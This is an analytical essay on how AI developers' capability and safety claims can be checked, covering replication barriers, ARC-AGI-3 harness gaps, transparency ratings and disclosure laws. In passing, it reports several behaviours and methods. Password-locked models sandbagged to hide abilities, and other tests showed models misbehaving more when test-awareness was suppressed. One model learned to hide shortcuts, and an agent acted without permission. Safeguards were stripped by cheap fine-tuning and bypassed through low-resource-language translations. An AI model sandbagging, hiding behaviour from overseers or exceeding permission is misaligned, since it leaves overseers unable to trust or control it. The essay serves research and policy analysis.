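The tobacco and PFAS cases are a poor guide to AI developers' claims about capability. A dangerous ability can help sell an AI model, whereas the toxicity of the PFAS chemical C8 never helped sell pans, and AI companies do publish alarming findings about their own products. The cases are a better guide to bad news that has no commercial use, such as the failure of a safeguard.

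Researchers could measure the bias in antidepressant trials because the FDA had records of the trials and knew what each was supposed to measure. No regulator has comparable records on frontier models, so examples of selective reporting can accumulate without anyone learning what share of all results they represent.

Lawsuits would reveal AI developers' files too late to solve this problem. Seventeen years passed between the glyphosate review and the release of the email about it, and DuPont's first warning about rats was about forty years old when a lawsuit revealed the company's files. The evidence was still useful because people were still using the same chemicals. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, so files released after two decades would be mostly of historical interest.

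Outsiders could also discover the harm from cigarettes without the companies' files. Hirayama linked passive smoking to lung cancer in 1981, and the US Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that it caused disease, twelve years before the main release of company documents. Epidemiologists could study smokers and their families directly. Researchers can similarly study a public AI model, but not one that a developer uses only internally.

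## Why outsiders can rarely repeat developers' tests

Even when a model is public, outsiders may be unable to repeat a particular test of it. *Replication*, which means repeating a test independently to see whether the reported result holds, depends on several things that the developer controls.

In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and said it met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety policy. OpenAI reported scores of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and 42.4% on a related test, ExploitGym. To confirm these scores, another laboratory would need the same model version, questions, prompts and tools, enough computing power, and permission to run the test and publish the result.

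### Six conditions for replication

Ordinary customers cannot get the version of Astra that OpenAI used for both tests, which lacked the production safeguards. Even the version with safeguards went first to a limited set of organisations, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. About eleven weeks later, OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Developers also retire models that researchers still need. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that roughly 100 academic papers relied on. It kept Codex available to researchers only after they complained. A model can also change while its name stays the same. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Dated version names help researchers test the same model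 again, but only until the developer withdraws that version.

The exact questions are often secret because a model could learn the answers in training if they were on the internet. Outsiders who use different questions may get a different score, even if everyone has worked carefully. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, but 7.8% on games that the test's makers do not publish.

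The prompts and tools are part of the *harness*, the software around a model. The harness controls which tools the model can use, what it remembers between steps and what happens when a conversation grows too long. If a developer publishes a score without these settings, other researchers have to guess them. If their score is lower, they cannot tell whether the developer exaggerated or they guessed the settings wrong.

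Running the test can be expensive. One run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $48,000, depending on the settings. Because results vary by chance, a careful team would want several runs, and five runs at $26,000 each would cost $130,000. Prices fall quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task, but testing Sol cannot confirm a claim about Astra.

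Permission is the main obstacle to repeating tests of dangerous abilities. Developers forbid customers from using their models to build malware or weapons, and a researcher testing for those abilities looks much like a criminal trying to use them. The developer may suspend the researcher's account, and even if it doesn't, the public model's safeguards usually block the test.

Finally, the team must be free to publish. Researchers who get special access often accept limits on what they may report, as METR did when it gave Anthropic a veto over its review. Other software companies have been stricter. Oracle's licences have long barred customers from publishing tests of its database without permission. This restriction is called the "DeWitt clause", after a computer scientist whose results had annoyed the company.

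### Which claims each level of access can test

Researchers' access to models varies, and some claims need much more access to check than others. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit requires more than sending a model questions and reading its answers.

| Access | What researchers can do | Claims they can test | What they still cannot establish |
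|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read the answers | Scores on available tests, and how often the public model refuses | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on their own examples | Whether a missing ability returns after a little training | How the model produces its answers |
| Internal activations | Read, and sometimes alter, the numbers a model computes as it works | Whether it recognises a test, and whether that changes its behaviour | Where it learned to do so |
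| Weights | Keep a copy, run it freely and change any part | Nearly any claim about the model itself, including with safeguards removed | What it learned from, and how well the company's separate filters work |
| Training records | Read the data, filtering rules and logs | Whether test questions were in the training data | How the finished model behaves |

Anyone who has a model's *weights*, which are its trained parameters, can fine-tune the model and read its activations as well as run it. Access to training records is separate, so a researcher could have all the records but no model to test. With open-weight models, researchers usually have the weights but not the records.

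Querying a model is a weak way to test a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Someone without the password would have judged the models incapable, but fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples often restored the hidden ability. Developers have reason to be careful about giving outsiders fine-tuning access. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety protection in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

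Activations matter more now that models often recognise tests. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the activation patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with noticing a test, and in some scenarios the model then misbehaved more often. This experiment gives much better evidence than asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested. No outsider could repeat it without Anthropic's help, because customers receive only the model's text.

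### Why outsiders cannot repeat the training

A leading training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars this year, and Bengio and colleagues report that training costs are growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If that continues, a grant that would pay for a leading run this year would cover 29% of one next year and 8% of one the year after, so a university that saved up for a run would fall further behind.

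Even researchers with enough money could not repeat the training, because developers keep the data and detailed methods secret. Training also involves chance, so a second run with the same data and methods would produce a somewhat different model. If that model behaved differently, researchers would struggle to tell whether the original report was wrong.

Researchers can check most published claims with a copy of the finished model, because claims such as test scores describe only that model. To check a claim about causes, they have to repeat the training. For example, to confirm that Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning taught its model to hide shortcuts, researchers would have to train one model with the penalty and one without it. They can do this with a small open-weight model and find out whether the effect occurs there, but not how large it was in Google's model.

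### ARC-AGI-3: one model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple grid games made by ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by playing. A score of 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline, which comes from people playing for the first time.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The September model, GPT-6 Astra, showed a similar gap, as did Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

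| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Losing earlier reasoning is a serious handicap in a game whose rules the player has to discover, and more reasoning effort did not make up for it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort on the standard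 harness.

A laboratory that tried to replicate the November result with the standard setup would have scored 30 points lower and might have wrongly accused OpenAI of exaggerating, even though the 100% is a real result. The standard score is better for comparing models on equal terms, and Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on that setup with about 80%. The adapted score better reflects what OpenAI's customers can get the model to do. For a dangerous ability, assessors should usually give more weight to the higher score, since an attacker would also look for the setup that works best.

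Outsiders sometimes get more out of a model than its developer does. In July 2026, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness had understated GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing old messages raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. That month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the same model scored 95.35% on the public games. In their harness, the model writes each game's rules as a small program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan.

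ARC Prize has not verified the 95.35% score. Zeng and colleagues also used a higher effort setting to rerun the games on which the model had scored below 80, and kept the better result. Even so, the figure is a reason for caution about low scores on dangerous-capability tests, because OpenAI wanted a high score and still scored far below what another team achieved with the same model.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet would exclude harnesses made specially for the test but accept general settings open to all customers, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported" (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). Without those details, comparisons can easily mislead. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, many people compared its 99.9% score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still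 an eightfold improvement in less than two months.

### FrontierMath: a record that outsiders could not match

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a mathematics test OpenAI had paid for. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it independently, and it scored about 10%.

The 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch AI used 290 problems and suggested that OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180, and with samples of that size the gap is about four times its standard error. Several differences between the tests could explain it. The newer problems may have been harder, and OpenAI may have used a better harness or given the model more computing power. ARC Prize, which had also tested o3 in December, reported that the released version was a different model, and an OpenAI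 employee said the company had optimised it for cost and everyday use.

The gap is therefore strong evidence that customers did not receive the performance in the headline, but only weak evidence that OpenAI's December figure was false, because OpenAI's own chart had included a lower score, obtained with less computing power, that was close to Epoch AI's. Nobody outside OpenAI could have found this out in January 2025, when the first full Safety Report included o3's test results, because the model was still unreleased. The episode no longer bears on current capability, since OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

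### Private testing before a leaderboard entry

Even on a public leaderboard, where someone other than the developer measures every model in the same way, the developer may still choose which model to enter. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test multiple versions privately before choosing, and that Meta, with 27 versions, was the extreme case.

If chance variation in the votes gives each rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions will on average be rated about 20 points too high. A rival that enters only one version gets no such advantage. Votes cast after the release reduce the error, because the company did not use them to choose the version, but the launch announcement usually comes before most of those votes.

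The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 was an unreleased experimental model tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the site tested it. The lower rank does not establish that the public model was bad at programming or mathematics, which the voters mostly did not test. Outsiders discovered the difference between the versions within days because Meta had released the weights of the public one.

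### Remedies and their limits

A *safe harbour* is a promise that people who follow certain rules will not be punished. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under the legal safe harbour, companies would agree not to sue researchers who search in good faith for dangerous behaviour and report it responsibly. Under the technical safe harbour, companies would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vet the researchers or by offering an independent appeal. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended safe harbours to California's governor.

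The technical promise may be the more useful of the two, since a company can end a project by closing an account without going to court. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own services. Safe harbours place little burden on developers and would help people who test public models, but they would not give anyone the unprotected version of GPT-6 Astra. Companies would also still need a way to tell a researcher from an attacker posing as one.

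Subsidised access would help with cost. OpenAI's programme for researchers has offered up to $1,000 in credits, about 4% of the price of running GPT-6 Astra once on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort with the standard harness. Larger grants would cover the price, but a company that gives them out also decides who gets to test its models. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained about a similar choice at the launch: "enthusiasts got an advance look; skeptics did not." With public funding for credits, someone other than the company would choose the researchers.

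Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, remove most of the obstacles. Researchers can keep the exact version, turn off its safeguards and run it as often as their computers allow. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open Qwen model that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The system ran for nine hours on one graphics processor, without internet access.

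Open models are better substitutes for closed models when testing some claims than others. If a developer announces a new way of detecting deception, researchers can try it on an open model, and a failure there would be a reason to doubt the method. But an open model's inability to plan a cyberattack is no evidence that GPT-6 Astra can't plan one. Frieder's result also took extensive engineering, including training the model further and compressing it to fit on the hardware, so another team could not expect the same score just from downloading Qwen.

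Independent benchmark groups such as ARC Prize, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis can keep their questions private and still test every model on them. They also gain the experience to notice when a setting matters. Since September 2026, ARC Prize has committed to publishing scores from both setups, clearly labelled. Readers still need to check the settings. Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable leads only at its maximum effort and that the two tie at 62 when Fable runs one setting lower.

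Outside groups mostly test the models that customers can use, usually after launch. They can then correct a misleading claim about a model's mathematical or programming ability within weeks. But to repeat OpenAI's ExploitBench test, they would need OpenAI to supply a model without safeguards, and would have to negotiate the terms.

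## How disclosure differs between companies and countries

OpenAI publishes the scores that outsiders would like to reproduce, but several of its competitors publish almost nothing about dangerous abilities. An assessor comparing companies therefore has plenty of evidence on some and almost none on others. Three groups of researchers have scored developers on what they disclose or promise, each using a different method.

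### Three sets of scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much a company makes public about its flagship model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items worth one point each. Of these items, 34 cover the resources behind the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public documents. Two people scored each item independently and agreed on 89% of items. Companies could then reply, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average, so a score partly reflects how much work a company put into the exercise.

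A company earns points on the index for publishing facts, even embarrassing ones. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, means that the company disclosed a great deal about its model Granite 3.3, not that the model is safe.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader judgement of how responsibly companies behave. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, and the institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another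 records whether anyone at the company endorsed the institute's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

SaferAI, another non-profit, rates only *safety frameworks*, the policies in which developers set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving firm commitments more credit than phrases like "may consider". The median score was 18%, and a company that matched the best score on every criterion would get just over 50%. G42 of the United Arab Emirates, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%.

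Companies do not always do what their published policies promise, as Stelling and colleagues point out. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing test results, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. A draft of the framework had also set specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and the final version left the limits out. Conversely, a company with careful practices but a terse policy would score badly if judged on the policy alone.

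| Developer | Country | Wan and colleagues: transparency, out of 100 | Future of Life Institute: safety grade (score, maximum 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues: safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 46 | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | US | 35 | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google | US | 41 | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | US | 31 | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| xAI | US | 14 | F (0.65) | 16% |
| Z.ai | China | Not scored | D- (0.88) | None published |
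| Alibaba | China | 26 | D- (0.87) | None published |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | F (0.47) | None published |
| Mistral | France | 18 | F (0.33) | None published |

The rankings differ because the researchers measured different things. DeepSeek scores slightly above Meta for transparency, but the safety panel gave DeepSeek a failing grade after finding no framework and little information about risk. Meta scores slightly above Google on frameworks because its written commitments are more explicit, but the safety panel graded Google well above Meta.

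Changes over time are harder to interpret. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same, and many of the new ones are stricter. Since the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *AI Safety Index* (2025), the three leaders' safety scores have barely moved, while DeepSeek's fell from 1.02 to 0.47 and xAI's from 1.17 to 0.65. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use between the two editions, which may explain part of the drop. Frameworks also change after researchers rate them. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a version that no longer commits the company to pausing on its own if risks grow too high.

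### Country and type of company

US companies disclose more than others on average, but IBM accounts for most of the difference in transparency scores. The nine US companies average 43 points, and the other four (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and AI21 Labs of Israel) average 35.5. Without IBM, the US average falls to 36.5. Two US companies, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, have the lowest scores. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) traces the gap between US and other companies to disclosures about usage, effects after release and accountability.

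The type of business matters more. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mainly sell to other businesses, and none of them builds frontier models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large developers want to avoid a bad score but have little to gain from a very good one.

Companies differ more sharply by country in whether they publish safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one. Nine were American, and the others were Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42. None was Chinese or from the European Union. Mistral and Z.ai both pledged at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute found none from either in mid-2026.

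Mistral came last in the safety index even though it has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is the only EU-based developer in any of the three ratings, so its scores are weak evidence about European companies in general.

### What Chinese developers publish

Open weights let outsiders test many Chinese models, but they don't reveal what the developer found in its own tests or what happened after release. The next table shows the points six developers earned in five parts of the transparency index, for models released in the first half of 2025 or earlier.

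| Developer | Model description (of 4) | Computing power (of 9) | Risks (of 5) | Usage (of 5) | Monitoring after release (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Google | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Meta | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek and Alibaba described their models much better than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did. But on risks, usage and monitoring, the two Chinese companies earned 1 point out of 34, compared with 19 for Anthropic and OpenAI. An assessor can therefore study how a Chinese model works and behaves, but has little evidence from the company about misuse or failures.

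DeepSeek has since published more, including safety tests in the supplementary material to its R1 paper, which *Nature* printed in September 2025. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel still gave all three Chinese companies failing grades on risk assessment. But it credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its model's tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai with being more transparent than other Chinese developers. Z.ai also answered the institute's survey, unlike xAI and Mistral.

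Chinese developers have reporting duties at home that foreign readers can easily overlook. National rules from 2023 require them to remove unlawful AI-generated content, adjust the model where necessary, and report incidents and user misuse to the authorities. Regulators also require security assessments before some services launch. In its section on incident reporting, the Future of Life Institute lists these duties for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, but no incident reports published by the companies.

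Chinese regulators may therefore know much more about these companies than international assessors do, and a company whose row is empty in an English-language index may still test its models. But the duties mainly concern unlawful content, and the institute found no binding national rule specifically about frontier risks. The files could contain a lot of banned text but little about whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

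Researchers can also miss public documents. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their search for the six companies that did not submit reports. The agent found material that the human team had missed on 14 items about the use of Alibaba's model and 12 about the use of Mistral's. The researchers added the relevant material to their reports. Without this second search, both companies might have appeared to disclose less than they do.

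### Two companies with 100 incidents each

Assessors can write in more detail about companies that disclose more. Several of the best-documented failures of 2026 are Anthropic's, including the gap in its biological filters, largely because Anthropic published them. Other developers may have had fewer failures, or they may not have disclosed them.

Suppose that two companies each have 100 incidents in a year.

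| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Share the company detects | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents detected | 80 | 20 |
| Share of detected incidents it publishes | 50% | 10% |
| Incidents published | 40 | 2 |

Two companies, A and B, could have the same number of incidents and still look very different. If A detects four times as many incidents as B and publishes five times as large a share of them, A will look 20 times worse. A company that improved its monitoring would likewise seem to become more dangerous.

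The number of published misuse reports varies just as widely. The Future of Life Institute lists nine OpenAI reports on malicious use of its systems between February 2024 and February 2026, three by Anthropic, one by Google and none by xAI or Mistral. The lack of reports from xAI does not show that criminals avoid its model, Grok. The amount of misuse also depends on the number of users, so a popular model can be misused more often even if its safeguards are better.

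Answering a survey honestly can also expose a company to criticism that it might have avoided by not answering. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, so its entry reads "No policy". xAI did not answer, so its entry reads "No information found", though it may have no such requirement either.

Transparency scores have the opposite bias from incident counts. Company A would score far above Company B because it publishes more, even though both have had the same number of incidents. Combining a transparency score with an incident count would not cancel out the biases, because neither measures how dangerous a company's models are.

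### Countries and languages missing from the data

Assessors also know more about some AI users than others. Six of the 13 companies in the transparency index, including Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, earned no points for usage data, a category that includes statistics by country. Published evidence on how people use AI therefore comes disproportionately from a few US companies. Open-weight models widen this gap. Alibaba, for example, receives no record of what people ask Qwen when they run it on their own computers.

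The companies that publish usage data have more customers in rich countries. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that people in Israel used Claude seven times as much as expected for the country's working-age population, while people in Nigeria used it a fifth as much as expected. A random sample of Claude conversations would therefore contain 35 times as many per working-age person from Israel as from Nigeria. Such a sample describes Claude's users accurately, but an assessor should not use it to describe how the world uses AI.

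The record of harm is similarly skewed. Much of what the Future of Life Institute's panel considered came from American courts, including lawsuits over suicides and a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. For Alibaba, the panel discussed an AI agent that had acted without permission. Part of this contrast must come from where people sue technology companies and where journalists report on them. Harm is less likely to reach an international assessment if it occurs in a country with few such lawsuits or is reported in a language the researchers do not read.

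These missing users may face greater risks. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and sent them to GPT-4. By trying several of these languages, they got past the model's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers have improved their models since then, but a good result in English is weak evidence of safety in Zulu. Assessors could at least state which languages a test covered.

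### Possible corrections

Companies could publish the number of incidents they detected, along with evidence of how reliably they detect them. To measure this, each company could stage 50 fake incidents and count how many its monitoring caught. If Company A caught 40 and Company B caught 10, their detection rates would be 80% and 20%. If Company A had also detected 80 real incidents and Company B 20, dividing those counts by the detection rates would give an estimated 100 real incidents at each company, so the difference in their counts would be due to detection.

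The estimate is much less certain for Company B, which has poor monitoring. Allowing for chance in the staged trial, the 95% range is about 90 to 120 incidents for Company A and 60 to 180 for Company B. Staged incidents may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make both estimates too low. Anthropic's widened search recovered all four known incidents, but a method that detects only half of all incidents would do the same about once in 16 tries.

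Assessors can also record non-disclosure as a finding, without the companies' cooperation. Wan and colleagues give no point for an item that a company has not published, so a company that discloses nothing appears at the bottom of the ranking instead of being left out. They make an exception for companies that say they do not have the information and name who does. This is sensible because a company that lacks information calls for a different remedy than one that withholds it.

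A missing point still does not show what the company would have reported. The Future of Life Institute's experts disagreed about how to treat missing information when they graded whistleblower protection at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. An international assessment could avoid this ambiguity by distinguishing between a company that reported no incidents, one that published nothing, and one whose main language the assessors did not search in. For Company B, the assessors would write that it published two incidents and did not disclose how many it detected. Readers could then see they have no basis for ranking it above Company A.

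The third correction, testing every model in the same way, makes the biggest difference for Chinese developers. The safety panel's grades for current harms draw partly on four sets of outside tests that do not depend on what a company publishes. Alibaba and Z.ai failed on risk assessment, but both received a C- for current harms, just below the C given to OpenAI and Google and well above Meta's D-. Much of the apparent difference in safety came from differences in what the companies published.

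The comparison is imperfect because the grades for current harms also cover known incidents and military contracts, and the public knows more about these for some companies than for others. The panel explicitly counted military work against only Anthropic, although several other companies in the index also seek defence contracts. The institute treats the outside tests as a minimum standard, and some of its reviewers described passing them as basic functionality.

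Shared tests can also cover more serious dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published results for Chinese and Western models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and deception. International assessors could cite such comparisons more often, since they provide evidence about developers that publish no risk reports. But testing a model cannot show how many incidents a company has recorded, so assessors still depend on what companies choose to report or must disclose by law.

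## Laws that require developers to disclose

By February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues described most AI risk management as voluntary, a few governments had begun to make parts of it compulsory. Their laws require developers to give evidence to officials. International assessors benefit only if those officials publish some of it or are free to pass it on.

| Regime | Who reports | What they report | Deadline for incidents | Who receives it | What the public sees |
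|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Technical documents, safety reports, serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | The AI Office | A summary of training content, sometimes a summary of the safety report |
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, a report on each new model, risks from internal use, critical incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | The framework and model reports, plus yearly incident totals from 2027 |
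| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California |
| China | Providers of public generative AI services | Security assessments, algorithm filings, unlawful content, cybersecurity incidents | 4 hours for most companies | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration | The names of approved services |
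| G7 Hiroshima framework | Any organisation that volunteers | Answers to a questionnaire | None | The OECD | All the answers |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises these models, and to publish a summary of the training content. The Act classifies the most capable models as posing *systemic risk*, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

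The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. It is optional, but *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the code's signatories. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

Signatories send the AI Office a safety report on each new model with systemic risk, explaining how they tested it and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. An assessor would want this document more than almost any other. But signatories have to publish only a summary, with sensitive parts removed, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

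The Code also gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The company then sends updates and a final report. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, these duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release.

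The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

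### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that redacts these documents must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

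The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable mistakes made in good faith. This brings California's developers closer to the sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's papers, who could keep quiet but not lie. The law does not solve the problem Dye described, because it does not require developers to list every test they ran.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another schedule the developer proposes. Europe has no close equivalent. The EU's safety report is due when a company puts a model on the market, so a model like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 might never need one. California should receive some information about such a model within months, but it doesn't publish the summaries.

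New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. All three states define a reportable incident the same way, according to the lawyers Arnold and Llerena in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

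The federal government may still override these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California was still applying SB 53 in September 2026.

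Two federal alternatives have since appeared. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that companies have begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump laid out. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board and set fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Four days of fines at that maximum would equal the largest penalty California can impose for one violation of SB 53.

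### China

China requires security assessments before companies launch chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion. The companies must also file details of their algorithms. The national standard for these assessments lists 31 kinds of risk, most of which concern unlawful content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. It calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

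The Cyberspace Administration publishes a register of approved services, which listed 346 by the end of March 2025. Each entry gives the service, company, region, date and filing number. An assessor can see from the register that a model passed, but not its test results.

Since November 2025, most network operators have had to report cybersecurity incidents above a set level of seriousness within four hours, or within one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure. These deadlines are much shorter than California's usual 15 days, but the rules were written for attacks, data leaks and outages on any network. A model that deceived its developer in a test without damaging a network would probably not trigger them.

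### The Hiroshima framework

The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, a questionnaire covering subjects from risk assessment to the labelling of AI-generated content. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The OECD publishes all of the companies' answers, so an assessor anywhere can cite them, and companies are easier to compare because they answer the same questions. But a company faces no penalty for a vague answer and has little reason to include anything it would not have published anyway. Companies also don't have to file a report when an incident occurs.

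### The Hugging Face breach

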